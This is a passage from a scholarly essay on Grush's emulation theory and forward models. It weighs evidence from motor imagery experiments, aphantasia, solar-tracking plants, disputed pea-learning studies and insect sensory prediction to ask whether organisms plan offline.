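The real hand stays at 10 cm throughout. The offline variance describes uncertainty about where the hand would be if the commands had reached the muscles.

The gain has to be zero because sensory feedback still correctly places the hand at 10 cm. If the gain stayed at 0.5, each correction would pull the imagined hand back towards the real one. The imagined position would reach 11 cm, then 11.5, then 11.75, and would never get past 12 however many commands followed.

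Without sensory input, the simulation drifts. Online, each reading brings the variance back to 1, however long the movement lasts. Offline, the variance grows by 1 with every command and reaches 16 after fifteen commands, a typical error of 4 cm. A flaw in the model increases the error further. If the arm is tired and moves only 1.8 cm for each command of +2, online corrections keep the average error below 0.2 cm. Offline, it grows by 0.2 cm with each command and reaches 2 cm after ten.

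Grush describes a ship's crew who face the same problem. They work out where the ship should be from its engine speed and rudder angle, mark the place on a map, and correct it with bearings on landmarks or stars. In thick fog they can carry on without bearings for a while, but the area where the ship might be grows by the hour. They can also use the map in harbour to compare routes they have not sailed, though the results are less reliable for longer routes.

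### Is imagery more than motor activity?

Motor imagery is imagining how it would feel to make a movement. In Grush's emulation theory, the brain's motor centres produce it by driving an emulator of the body in the way just described. In the rival theory, which he calls the simulation theory and associates with Marc Jeannerod, imagery is the activity of the motor centres when they are disconnected from the body. Jeannerod and Frak called it "a subliminal activation of the motor system". Both theories predict activity in motor areas when people imagine moving, so such activity is not evidence for one over the other. They differ on whether the brain also needs a model that predicts the results of motor commands.

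Grush compares imagery to a pilot using a flight simulator. The simulator turns her movements of the controls into instrument readings and a cockpit view. Under the simulation theory, a pilot who moved her hands and feet in an empty room would somehow get the same readings and view. Grush concedes that perhaps nobody holds this theory in the form he attacks, and that some of its supposed defenders may have meant something closer to his own theory.

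He argues that commands and sensations have different formats. A motor plan specifies muscle tensions or joint angles over time, while an imagined movement resembles the signals that come from receptors in the muscles and tendons. To get from one to the other, the brain must send the plan through the body or through a model of it. The difference is easier to see in visual imagery. Someone who imagines turning a letter "b" by hand, and then a letter "d", may use the same twist of the wrist both times, but the resulting images are different, so the command alone cannot explain them.

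Several commentators question whether plans and sensations have different formats. Opher Donchin and Amir Raz cite evidence that the brain plans reaches in visual coordinates, and Ricarda Schubotz and Yves von Cramon suggest that plans may consist of the sensory effects a person expects. If so, a motor plan might already be an image. But this doesn't explain how a person imagines a result they don't yet know. A plan can include the look of a rotated letter only if something has worked out how the letter will look, and Grush assigns that job to the emulator.

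Grush answers with phantom limbs, which some people feel after an amputation. Some can move the phantom at will, while others feel it as paralysed. Those in the second group often had a paralysed limb for some time before losing it. Grush suggests that during the paralysis the emulator learned that no command changed anything, and that it kept predicting this afterwards. These patients seem able to plan the movement, since they can say exactly what they cannot do, yet they don't feel the phantom move. If planning a movement were the same as imagining it, they should feel it move.

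Phantom limbs also provide a counterexample. Barbara Tomasino and colleagues cite a patient who was born without a hand but could imagine moving both hands. An emulator of the missing hand could never have learned from that hand's signals. Grush's reply to them does not address this patient. He had already acknowledged in a note that emulators may not always adapt to paralysis, but said that his theory does not depend on their doing so. The example of the letters therefore supports him better than the phantoms do, because it works however emulators acquire their predictions.

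### From moving an arm to picturing a room

The same scheme extends to vision if the emulator predicts what the eyes would receive, as in Bartlett Mel's robot Murphy, which planned its reaches using an internal image. An emulator can also run without commands. Grush's examples are imagining a vase of flowers, where nothing changes, and imagining billiard balls colliding, where the emulator applies its own rules about how balls move.

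He distinguishes two ways of producing a visual image. A modal emulator, which is tied to a particular sense, predicts how a pattern of light and dark on something like the retina will change. An amodal emulator predicts how objects and surfaces are arranged around the organism. Suppose someone facing a white cube steps to the right. The modal emulator shifts a square across a grid, while the amodal emulator represents the cube as now slightly to the person's left, and the brain can then calculate how the cube would look from there. If the brain skips this last step, it produces spatial imagery without a picture.

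Mark Wexler doubts that modal emulators could do much. A step to the side changes the shape of the cube's image as well as its position. The change depends on the cube's depth, which can't be determined from the first image alone because countless solids of different shapes could have produced it. He concludes that all emulators may be amodal. Grush accepts that modal emulators have severe limits but thinks they are useful for eye movements, which shift the whole image together. He cites neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that begin to respond just before an eye movement brings a stimulus into the area they cover. He also doesn't expect evolution to have produced a single strategy for all visual processing.

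Amodal emulators matter more for decoupled thought because they can include things that no sense is detecting. A picture of a rock with a predator behind it shows only the rock, but a spatial model can include the predator. Likewise, the woman planning to move the sofa needs the width of the door and the length of the sofa more than a picture of either. Terry Dartnall describes someone who looks at an unfinished jigsaw puzzle, leaves the room, and discovers where a piece fits by turning it in imagination. He considers this as much an empirical discovery as turning the piece by hand. The discovery is certainly new to the person who makes it, but they wouldn't notice an error in the remembered shape until they went back and tried the piece.

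Grush argues that spatial models of this kind differ from both pictures and sentences. Like sentences, they have parts that can be recombined, because each object has its own properties and relations. But they change according to the laws of movement, not only the laws of logic. He suggests that they may be the mental models that, according to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, people use in reasoning. Hongbin Wang and Yingrui Yang object that some thoughts, such as "everyone in the group is either a doctor or a lawyer", have no obvious spatial form. Grush agrees that emulators do not perform logical operations, and says that some other system must draw inferences from the models they supply.

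According to the theory, the spatial emulator runs online during perception, and people perceive its prediction after the senses have corrected it. Grush calls this "a controlled hallucination process", a phrase he credits to Ramesh Jain. One piece of evidence is a nineteenth-century experiment in which Ernst Mach prevented people's eyes from moving and then showed them something that would normally make them look to the side. They saw the whole scene jump briefly in the opposite direction, as though the visual system had predicted the effect of an eye movement that never took place.

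Georgi Stojanov and Mark Bickhard raise the problem of change blindness. If splashes of mud appear on a photograph while a large part of it changes, most viewers fail to notice the change. A system that continually compared its predictions with sensory input ought to detect it. Grush suggests that the emulator may leave out the detail that changed, or that attention may affect how much the emulator is corrected. Either explanation is possible, but each makes the theory harder to test. If attention can alter the gain, the reliability of the signals no longer determines how closely perception should follow the senses.

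### Would a lookup table count as a model?

An emulator only has to give the same outputs as the body for the same inputs, and Grush describes two very different ways to do this. A lookup table stores past movements and their results, and for each new command it returns the result of the closest stored match. In the example of the hand, one row would read "10 cm, +2, 12 cm". An articulated emulator has a separate part for each important variable of the body, such as the angle of the elbow or the tension in a muscle, and these parts affect one another as the variables do. Grush assumes for most of his theory that the brain's emulators are more like articulated ones, but he treats this as a question for experiment.

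A lookup table can run offline. The controller looks up 10 cm and +2, gets 12 cm, then looks up 12 cm and +2 and gets 14 cm. This works only if each result includes the state needed for the next lookup. If the table stored how a movement feels but not the resulting posture, the controller would have to stop after one step.

Size is a more serious limitation. For an arm with six joints, each with ten distinguishable positions and ten possible commands, a complete table would need a trillion rows. A real table would have gaps, mostly for movements the animal has never made, which are the ones it has most reason to try out in imagination first. An articulated emulator can combine familiar variables in new ways. If the hand is holding a hammer, changing the weight variable adjusts every prediction, whereas a table would need new rows throughout.

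Whether a table also represents the arm depends on the theory of representation. In his reply to the commentaries, Grush says that something is a representation if and only if a system uses it to stand for something else. A chess player who tries out moves on a second board uses that board to represent the game. By this standard, a table that the controller uses in place of the arm represents the arm, even though no part of the table corresponds to the elbow. Francisco Calvo Garzón, the Calvo who later wrote about plants, objects that whether this is a theory of representation at all depends on how the emulator works, and adds that brains are unlikely to contain lookup tables. The second point seems right, but it leaves open whether a lookup table in some other system would be a model. I would count it as one, though a poor one for planning.

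Webb asks how much simpler than this a model could be. Locusts suppress some visual signals during rapid eye movements, and crickets suppress their hearing in a similar way, with precise timing, while they sing. In both cases the animal anticipates the effect of its own action, but it seems odd to call a signal that means little more than "ignore this now" a model of anything. Webb considers whether the ability to run offline might mark the difference. Grush would like a principled boundary between emulation and other kinds of anticipation but admits he does not have one. We could at least separate these cases by requiring that each prediction can serve as the starting point for the next. The table passes this test, but a signal that only suppresses hearing fails because it does not describe a state from which the cricket could act.

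### Useful online, useless offline?

A forward model is no use for imagining if the animal cannot disconnect it from its muscles. Donchin and Raz raise a different difficulty, that motor control and imagery place different demands on the model. A model used to control movement has to be fast but can be rough, because feedback will correct it. A model used for imagery doesn't need to be any faster than the body, but it should predict accurately what the action would feel like. Accuracy matters more offline because, as in the earlier example of the tired arm, the same flaw that causes a small, steady error online causes a growing one offline.

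Grush does not answer this point directly, but replies that the Kalman filter is only one example of emulation, that a mechanism that switches signals on or off may suit some purposes better, and that the brain may contain many separate emulators. If imagery has its own emulator, it doesn't matter that the one for motor control is rough. But then Clark and Grush's account of how thinking began is less appealing, because it assumes that a circuit for smoother reaching acquired a second use.

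A rough model may still be good enough to choose between actions. If it overestimates every movement by a tenth, it still correctly predicts which of two imagined reaches is shorter. Errors matter when the options are close, when a plan has many steps, or when the model is wrong about only one of the options.

Besides an accurate model and a way to disconnect it, the animal needs a way to start the model from a remembered or invented situation. A model that always started from the present could not help with a door on the other side of town. To compare two actions, the animal also has to remember the result of the first while it simulates the second. Grush says that an emulator does none of this by itself. He leaves the decision to go offline and the choice of a starting point to memory and to executive processes that his theory doesn't describe. Evidence that an animal predicts the effects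 of its own movements is therefore not enough to show that it can plan them.

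## Do people imagine by running forward models?

The evidence that people predict the results of their own movements is older and firmer than the evidence that they can run those predictions offline. Much of the evidence for prediction goes back to the experiment with unseen hands that Grush cited. In *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration* (1995), Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan tested eight men, who made 300 movements each. On each trial a man saw his arm for two seconds, the light went out, and he moved his thumb slowly along a straight line until he heard a tone. He then used a trackball in his other hand to place a cursor where he thought the thumb was. The men overestimated how far the thumb had moved, and this error peaked at 0.9 cm after about a second of movement. The variance of their estimates also rose for a second, then levelled off at about 2 cm².

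On some trials a motor pushed the hand along or resisted it. People overestimated more when the motor helped and less when it resisted, but the variance stayed the same. A Kalman filter reproduced all of this once Wolpert and colleagues made its forward model exaggerate the effect of force on the arm. They added the exaggeration to match people's tendency to overestimate, so the filter explains why the motor changed the error as it did, but not why people overestimate rather than underestimate. In *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, a conference paper on the same experiment, they wrote that one can fully account for the results "only if" the brain combines its commands with feedback from the arm. The journal article has "if" instead, which is safer because ruling out pure feedback and pure prediction doesn't rule out every other mechanism.

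Wolpert and colleagues suggested also testing patients who have lost feeling in their limbs. These patients' errors should keep growing for as long as they move. Imagined movements should drift too, but there is no real movement to compare them with, so imagery researchers began by measuring how long they take.

### Timing imagined movements

In *The timing of mentally represented actions*, Decety, Jeannerod and Prablanc (1989) showed people chosen for their good visual imagery a target 5, 10 or 15 metres away. They then either walked to it without seeing it or imagined doing so. Walking and imagining took almost exactly the same time. This fits Grush's theory, since an emulator would go through the same steps at the same pace as the body.

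The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn offered a more mundane explanation of such results. People know roughly how long it takes them to walk ten metres, so when an experimenter asks them to imagine it, they wait about that long before reporting that they have arrived. If so, the matching times reflect this knowledge and don't reveal how people imagine walking.

Both explanations can account for the second experiment, in which the same people carried 25 kg on their shoulders. Their real walks took no longer than before, but their imagined walks took about 30 per cent longer. Pylyshyn could reply that people expect a heavy load to slow them down. A forward model would also overestimate the time if it included the load but the imagined commands were still those for ordinary walking, without the extra force people use in a real walk to make up for the weight.

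Brain damage can separate the ability to move from the ability to imagine moving. Sirigu and colleagues (1996), in *The mental representation of hand movements after parietal cortex damage*, asked patients to imagine moving their fingers or pointing at a target, and to predict from this how long the movements would take. Patients with damage only to the parietal cortex, which helps to combine vision with information about the body, did worse than both healthy people and a patient with damage to the primary motor area, which sends many of the brain's commands to the muscles. This suggests that imagining a movement depends on more than the ability to command it, as Grush's theory requires. But Pylyshyn's explanation remains possible, because the damage might have destroyed knowledge about timing. Another patient, with motor cortex damage on one side, imagined their weak hand moving as slowly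 as it really did. Either the model of that hand had adjusted to the damage, or the patient had noticed that the hand was slow.

Later experiments have often found that real and imagined movements don't take the same time. McAteer, Waltzing and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of physical practice on the duration of motor imagery*, had 31 people type eight-digit sequences with four fingers and also imagine typing them. Over three days, the participants practised two of the sequences 150 times a day and two others ten times a day, and didn't practise the remaining two. Practice made both real and imagined typing faster, but imagined typing took longer than real typing both before and after practice. The gap narrowed by the last day, though no more for the practised sequences than for the others. Part of the gap may come from the method, because people pressed a key when they began and finished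 imagining, and deciding that one has finished takes time that real typing doesn't need.

But imagined movements don't always lag. *Differential temporal dynamics in motor imagery*, published in 2026, reports that imagery tends to run slightly past the point where an observed action stopped. The overrun is smaller for a robot's actions than for a person's, perhaps because people have no model of a robot's body to run.

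*Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which doing mental arithmetic at the same time slowed people's imagined movements but not their real ones. Magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that helps people hold information in mind and update it, had the same effect. These results count against Jeannerod's view that an imagined action is simply an action whose execution the brain prevents. They are less of a problem for Grush, since the executive processes that he left outside the emulator might well compete with arithmetic.

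The same researchers pooled 697 brain-imaging papers and found that 60 per cent of the brain volume active during motor imagery was also active during tasks that test working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information. Only 28 per cent was also active during real movement. Much of this difference arises because the working-memory network is larger. When they compared networks of equal size, the overlap was 36 per cent with working memory and 32 per cent with movement, which does not clearly favour either side.

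Their review also includes a more useful finding, from recordings in the primary motor cortex during imagined wrist movements. Some of the activity developed over time as it does in a real movement, but in a pattern across the neurons that sends nothing to the muscles. A brain that could do this would be able to disconnect its motor activity from the muscles, which offline use of a motor model requires.

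### An imagined touch

People feel less pressure when they press a finger with their other hand than when a machine presses it equally hard. The usual explanation is that a forward model predicts the touch and the brain weakens sensations it has predicted. In *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement*, Kilteni, Andersson and colleagues (2018) tested whether imagining the press would also weaken the sensation of a real touch.

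A motor pressed on each participant's left index finger for three seconds with a force between 1 and 3 newtons. Meanwhile the participant relaxed the right hand, pressed a sensor just above the left finger, or imagined pressing it. The right hand never affected the force on the left finger. Afterwards the participant moved a slider until the motor seemed to press as hard as before. Twelve people took part, and another twelve did the same with the sensor and the right hand 25 cm to the side. The table gives the average force they chose, in newtons, compared with a real average of 2 newtons.

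| What the right hand did | Sensor above the left finger | Sensor 25 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 2.09 | 1.98 |
| Pressed | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| Stayed still while the person imagined pressing | 1.91 | 2.06 |

Both pressing and imagining reduced the felt force by about 9 per cent when the sensor was above the finger, but neither made a significant difference when it was to the side. In a third experiment, with twelve more people, imagining the press during the touch had a significant effect, but imagining it five seconds before did not. Small unnoticed movements are an unlikely explanation, because electrodes over a muscle of the right index finger showed no significant increase in activity during imagery.

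This is the most direct test because it measures something that the theory attributes to the predicted sensation itself. Activity in motor areas could come from the command alone, and two processes can take the same time for unrelated reasons. Pylyshyn's explanation is also much weaker here because it relies on what people already know. Most people know how long it takes to walk across a room, but few know that their own touch feels weaker than a machine's, and fewer still would guess that the difference disappears when the hands are 25 cm apart. Distraction can't easily explain the result either, because people with their hands apart rated the imagery as just as vivid and difficult, and their sense of touch was unaffected.

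Kilteni and colleagues conclude that imagined and real presses weaken touch by a similar amount, but their data are also consistent with a large difference. The confidence interval for the difference between pressing and imagining runs from −0.157 to 0.141 newtons, while the effect of imagining is only about 0.18 newtons. The imagery was also only partly offline, because although the right hand did not move, a real force was acting on the left finger and participants were told to imagine pressing equally hard.

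A more basic objection is that weakened touch may have an explanation other than a forward model. The title of one paper, *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences*, names one. Regression to the mean is a tendency to judge an uncertain stimulus as closer to the average than it is. This could make a strong press feel weaker without any prediction of touch. In its simplest form, though, it should also make a weak press feel stronger, and it doesn't obviously explain why the position of an imagined press should matter.

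### The cerebellum and words left unsaid

*The illusion of internal models in biological movement* criticizes internal models much more broadly. It argues that decades of research have found brain activity that correlates with the models' predictions, but no causal evidence that any brain region computes or uses such a model.

Researchers who believe in forward models usually look for them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Most earlier studies could not separate activity before a self-made touch from activity caused by the touch. In *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*, Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026) addressed this by recording the brain's magnetic fields, which change within milliseconds. Their 24 participants tapped a device with the right index finger, which triggered a puff of air that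 pressed a membrane against the left index finger. The device was either directly above the left finger or 25 cm to the side.

When the hands were aligned, activity in the cerebellum in the half-second before the touch was more closely related to later activity in the touch area of the cortex. The tap and the touch were the same in both positions, so the difference looks like a prediction being sent to the cortex. This is still a correlation, and the sceptics want causal evidence. Wolpert and colleagues had proposed a causal test in 1995, which was to see whether people with cerebellar damage underestimate how far an unseen hand has moved. Job and colleagues' participants also made real movements rather than imagined ones, but Van Caenegem and colleagues found activity in the same part of the cerebellum, lobule VI, during motor imagery.

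People also seem to predict the sound of words they prepare but never say. Parrell, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Audiomotor prediction errors drive speech adaptation*, asked people to read words aloud from a screen. On some trials the word turned red after 200 milliseconds, a signal to stay silent. When they would have spoken, they instead heard a recording of themselves from the previous trial with the vowel slightly altered. When they next spoke, they shifted their vowel in the opposite direction, about a third as far as when they had heard an altered vowel while speaking. The recording had no such effect when people knew beforehand that they wouldn't have to speak.

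Planning a word therefore appears to be enough for the brain to predict its sound. If a forward model can work from a plan instead of an efference copy, running it offline may be easier than the standard account implies, because the brain wouldn't have to issue a command and then block it. However, the participants in this experiment were about to speak and were not asked to imagine anything.

### Planning without pictures

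Some people report that they cannot picture anything, a condition that the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. If thinking about absent things depended on picturing them, these people should find planning very hard.

In 2022, Zoë Pounder and colleagues compared 20 people with lifelong aphantasia and 20 people with typical imagery, matched for age and IQ. In one task, participants looked at two arrangements of coloured balls and worked out the smallest number of moves that would turn one into the other, without moving any balls. The two groups were equally accurate, although those with aphantasia slowed down more as the number of moves increased. In a test of mental rotation, only those who reported no imagery at all were slower. Although the balls stayed in view throughout the planning task, solving it involved comparing sequences of moves that nobody had made,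 which is close to what the strict criterion requires.

People with aphantasia seem to differ from others in their imagery, not just in how they describe it. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested this in 2018 by showing a different pattern to each eye. People then see only one of the patterns at a time, and most are more likely to see the one they have just imagined. People with aphantasia showed no such bias.

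They may solve these problems in another way. Zeman's group had earlier studied MX, a man who suddenly lost his imagery in his sixties. He could still judge whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Most people take longer the further they have to turn the object in their imagination, but his response times didn't show this pattern.

People with aphantasia may still plan with forward models, since a person could run one of Grush's amodal emulators without experiencing anything like seeing. They might equally be using words or rules. To find out, researchers could repeat the touch experiment with people who report no feeling of movement when they try to imagine moving. If trying to imagine the movement still made a real touch feel weaker, the model would be running without the experience.

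A model of one's own movements also seems unnecessary for some kinds of imagery. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed by damage to the brainstem. They have great difficulty judging whether a pictured hand is a left or a right one, which people normally do by imagining their own hand in that position. Yet they can mentally rotate abstract shapes as well as anyone. The motor system appears to help people imagine their hands and to contribute much less when they imagine other objects.

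### From lifting a cup to knowing what it weighs

Most of what people think about is very different from imagined presses and rotated shapes. The most ambitious attempt to extend forward models to this wider range of thought is Pezzulo's (2011) *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*. He argues that knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case both come from predicting the results of action.

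Pezzulo gives the example of a person lifting a cup of wine. A forward model predicts how the lift will feel, and the prediction depends on the cup's weight. At this stage she knows the weight only in the sense that she lifts with the right force. But if she imagines the lift while holding back the movement, she can tell from the predicted feeling how heavy the cup is, and use this to decide whether it would make a good paperweight. He thinks that people make longer plans by chaining short predictions together, and he describes thinking as "internalized situated action".

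Pezzulo defends this view against two rivals. The first explains behaviour by skilled coupling alone, and has trouble accounting for a 1990 experiment in which people picked up a horizontal cylinder and carried it to a target. They grasped it awkwardly if this would leave the hand comfortable at the end, so their first movement depended on a posture they had not yet reached. The second holds that the brain translates sensorimotor information into abstract symbols before reasoning with it. Pezzulo objects that nobody has explained how such a translation could have developed, and that there is no real evidence of the symbols in the brain.

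His account works well for facts that an action would reveal. Someone who wonders which of two suitcases in the attic is heavier can imagine lifting each. But people also know a great deal that they couldn't find out this way. She may know that her sister gave her the smaller suitcase, and she couldn't learn that by imagining that she picked it up or opened it. She could imagine asking her sister, but the imagined answer would be right only because she already remembered who gave it to her.

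Another difficulty is that people also imagine long events, such as journeys. Sandini, Mohan and colleagues (2018), in *Social Cognition for Human-Robot Symbiosis*, note that forward models generally cover short periods, such as the time it takes to turn a door handle. For longer simulations, people draw on memories of past events and use a different network of brain areas. This division makes sense because errors accumulate offline. A person planning next week's trip to the station would do badly if she had to predict every step of the walk, but she can instead remember that it takes twenty minutes.

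Hommel (2015), in *The theory of event coding (TEC) as embodied-cognition framework*, accepts that people acquire most of their concepts by acting and perceiving, but denies that they must re-enact those experiences to use the concepts. He argues that a person can think of a unicorn by combining what she has learned about horses and horns, and can read silently without measurable activity in the motor system. He is criticizing other theorists of embodied cognition, but the point also applies to Pezzulo, whose evidence includes activity in sensorimotor areas during memory and language tasks. Such activity could be a trace of how people learned a concept and play no part in their reasoning. Hommel accepts that people can simulate a familiar routine, such as making coffee, and compare ways of doing it. He adds that nobody has a detailed theory of how overt action turns into thought.

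A forward model could supply the inner voice in verbal thinking without contributing to the reasoning. Talking silently to oneself is imagined speech, and the experiment with withheld words suggests that people predict the sound of what they plan to say. But someone thinking about the liability of gun manufacturers can't tell whether her conclusion follows by predicting how the word "therefore" will sound.

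The participants in the touch experiment used a prediction about a movement they weren't making, which is good evidence that one kind of imagery uses a forward model offline. But they imagined a single press and had no alternative to compare it with, so they didn't do what the strict criterion requires. The people with aphantasia who solved the puzzle with the balls came much closer, but nobody knows whether they used forward models. Proof that all human planning runs on forward models still wouldn't settle whether cognition requires planning.

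## Which plants and animals act or plan offline?

Researchers can't ask a plant or a rat to imagine something, so they look for offline processing in organisms' behaviour and cell activity. They can easily find behaviour that continues after its target has gone, but showing that the organism weighed up alternatives is much harder, because a memory trace or an internal clock can often produce the same movement.

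A Venus flytrap closes only if an insect touches the sensitive hairs inside it twice in quick succession, within 40 seconds according to Calvo and Keijzer. Lee, in *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?*, says that the first touch leaves an electrical charge that lasts for up to 20 seconds, and that a second touch raises it past the level at which the trap closes. Needing two touches probably keeps the plant from closing on things that aren't prey, or on prey too small to be worth the energy. The charge is a trace of past contact, but a leaky bucket that tips over when two cupfuls arrive close together works in much the same way.

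While a desert ant searches for food, it keeps a running total of the directions and distances it has walked, which researchers call path integration. It can then head straight home across ground it has never crossed. If someone picks it up and puts it down some way to the side, it walks to where the nest would be if the nest had moved with it. So something in the ant guides it towards an absent target, but the total gives only one direction, and the ant doesn't need to consider any others. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, modelled this kind of navigation with an artificial neural network that combines path integration with separate memories of landmarks and has no map of the whole area. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* adds that researchers have not found insect cells like those that support such a map in mammals, although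 insects might use quite different cells.

### Leaves that turn before dawn

Calvo and Keijzer credit *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, with offline cognition. Schwartz and Koller (1986), in *Diurnal Phototropism in Solar Tracking Leaves of Lavatera cretica*, measured how closely its leaves follow the sun. On a clear day, the leaf blades stayed within 12 degrees of the sun's compass direction from sunrise to sunset. On an overcast day, they lay flat. During the night after a clear day, the blades moved from facing the sunset to a resting position at right angles to their stalks. They stayed there for some time, then turned before dawn to face where the sun was about to rise.

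To test whether the leaves needed the sun to face the expected sunrise, Schwartz and Koller moved plants indoors at sunset. Calvo and Keijzer describe three cabinets: one dark, one lit by lamps during normal daylight hours, and one lit constantly from above. Under constant light, the leaves lay flat. In the other two cabinets, they faced the expected sunrise the next morning and continued to do so for three or four days, although no light had come from that direction since the move. After that, the leaves in the dark stayed in their resting position, and those under the daytime lamps lay flat.

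Calvo and Keijzer explain this by a circadian clock, an internal oscillator with a cycle of about 24 hours. Bechtel describes the basic design, which researchers first worked out in fruit flies. The cell copies a gene called *period* into messenger RNA, which it uses to make the protein PER. PER then moves into the nucleus and helps to shut down the gene. Production falls, the existing PER gradually breaks down, and when little remains the gene becomes active again. PER peaks about eight hours after its RNA, so the gene is always responding to earlier production. This delay makes the PER level rise too far and then fall too far, much as late feedback made the hand overshoot the cup. Such a loop could still settle to a steady level, and researchers needed a mathematical model to show that it can keep oscillating with biologically plausible values.

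Plants have a clock of the same general type. In 2009, Calvo and Keijzer wrote that plants and animals use the same molecular networks for it. Calvo Garzón and Keijzer corrected this in *Plants* (2011), explaining that the proteins differ but play similar roles in the oscillation. The same article cites *Is cognition a matter of representations?* (García Rodríguez and Calvo Garzón, 2010) for the view that a common set of principles can explain adaptive behaviour in plants and animals.

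A clock can determine when a leaf turns, but not in which direction. Schwartz and Koller concluded that the leaf probably stores the direction in the pulvinus, the joint that moves the blade. A seedling's first leaves needed three or four cycles of simulated sunrise and sunset before they would turn towards the expected dawn. The night-time movement therefore seems to combine two of the simpler abilities, storing a trace of the direction from past mornings and using a clock to time the turn.

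Bechtel argues that a circadian clock represents the time of day. Fruit flies emerge from their pupae at dawn and chipmunks forage when predators are least likely to catch them, and organisms keep up such timing without light or temperature cues. In a footnote, he compares a clock that has lost contact with these cues to one of Grush's emulators running without signals from the body. He adds that a controller that had never been coupled to its target would not represent it.

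If Bechtel is right, the leaf is a problem for anyone who wants to exclude plants by requiring decouplable representations. The plant's clock guides appropriate behaviour while the sun is absent, as Clark required of a strong stand-in. It also belongs to a general scheme, since each stage of its cycle corresponds to a different hour. Lee discusses the common objection that plants can't be cognitive because they lack representations, but on Bechtel's account they have at least one and can use it offline.

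The leaf fails the strict criterion only because nothing in the experiments suggests that it compares facing east with other positions, such as lying flat. A direct response to light would be enough to make the leaves lie flat under cloud, so the fact that this position is better for diffuse light doesn't show that they choose it.

Sunflowers are more like *Lavatera* than Clark's example suggests. He used them to illustrate tracking that depends on some physical trace of the sun, but they also swing back during the night to face east, as Brooks, Atamian and Harmer (2023) describe in *Multiple light signaling pathways control solar tracking in sunflowers*. The east side of the stem grows more by day and the west side more by night. In 2016, Atamian, Harmer and colleagues reported that young sunflowers kept up this daily swing for several days under a fixed overhead lamp. Clark's verdict on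 the sunflower can still stand because the plant doesn't weigh up options, but not on the grounds that its movement depends on a trace of the sun.

Plant scientists also write of roots making decisions. Lee describes how *Abutilon theophrasti* spreads its roots widely when it grows alone but may restrict them when it has a competitor, depending on how nutrients are distributed in the soil. The plant combines information about competitors and nutrients, but both are acting on its roots as they grow, so current input is enough to explain the result.

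### Can a pea learn what a breeze means?

According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, disputes about plant intelligence are mostly about how to interpret the evidence. One exception is a claim about learning in peas, where the evidence itself is disputed. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) reported that garden peas can learn that one event signals another. A plant with this ability could prepare for much more than the daily events that its internal clock covers.

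Each seedling grew in the dark at the foot of a Y-shaped tube, with a small fan and a blue light that could be attached to either arm. Three times a day for three days, the fan blew alone for an hour, the fan and light ran together for half an hour, and the light stayed on alone for another half hour. For some plants the fan was always on the same arm as the light, and for others it was always on the opposite arm. On the fourth day, when the seedlings were tall enough to grow into one arm, the lights stayed off. Plants with no fan that day all grew into the arm where they had last received light. When the fan was placed so that, going by the training, light would come from the other arm, about two-thirds of the plants grew into that arm instead.

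A simpler explanation is that a breeze might interfere with a plant's growth towards the light, making plants with a fan grow into either arm at random. Half of them would then grow into the arm that the fan predicted, compared with none of the plants without a fan. In a group of 13 plants, the difference between a half and two-thirds is only about two plants.

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and had someone record which way each plant grew without knowing how it had been treated. The table compares plants that had a fan on the fourth day with plants that didn't. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fan had no effect.

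| Position of fan and light in training | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Same arm | 13 and 10 plants, p = 0.0027 | 61 and 60 plants, p = 0.335 |
| Opposite arms | 13 and 9 plants, p = 0.0017 | 42 and 40 plants, p = 0.387 |

This result is inconclusive, because Markel's plants without a fan were only slightly more likely to grow towards the last light than away from it. If plants don't reliably return to the last light, a fan has little to override, and a real effect of learning would be hard to detect. Markel also used a different variety of pea and had to discard about 40 per cent of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues called the protocol unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel replied in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative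 learning'* (2020) that the differences between the two set-ups could not account for the failure.

So the original result has no independent support. Colaço (2023), in *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, goes further and says it does not replicate, though he notes that supporters intend to try again. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of earlier experiments on plant association, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results. More recently, *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* described tomato plants exposed to ultrasound and drought together. When they were later exposed to only one of the two, their genes responded as they had to the other. The study presents this as confirming the work on peas, but it measured gene activity after a single training session and did not repeat the tube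 experiment.

A successful replication would show that peas can learn by association, like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a sound that had come before food. The plant would be anticipating light that wasn't there, but it would be responding to a fan blowing on it at the time, and it wouldn't need to predict what would happen if it grew the other way.

### Insects that predict the effects of their own movements

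In *Neural mechanisms for prediction* (2004), Barbara Webb described the evidence needed to show that an insect has a forward model. When the insect moves, a signal from its motor system should affect the particular sensations the movement causes. The signal should match those sensations in size and timing, and it should change if the relation between movement and sensation changes, for example after an injury.

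Other effects can easily look like prediction. Some of a cockroach's wind-sensitive nerve cells become much less sensitive when it flies, partly because its posture in flight pinches the nerve, which involves no prediction. Other wind-sensitive cells receive a signal from the part of the nervous system that drives the wings, and this signal could be predictive.

A singing cricket suppresses its own hearing in time with its song, which lets it keep hearing rivals nearby. This comes closer to passing Webb's tests, but the suppression does not get stronger when the wings move more vigorously. For the last test, Webb cites crickets that lost part of the sense organ they use to detect an approaching attacker. They corrected the direction of their escape only if they had been free to move around after the injury, as one would expect if they had to relearn what their own movements felt like.

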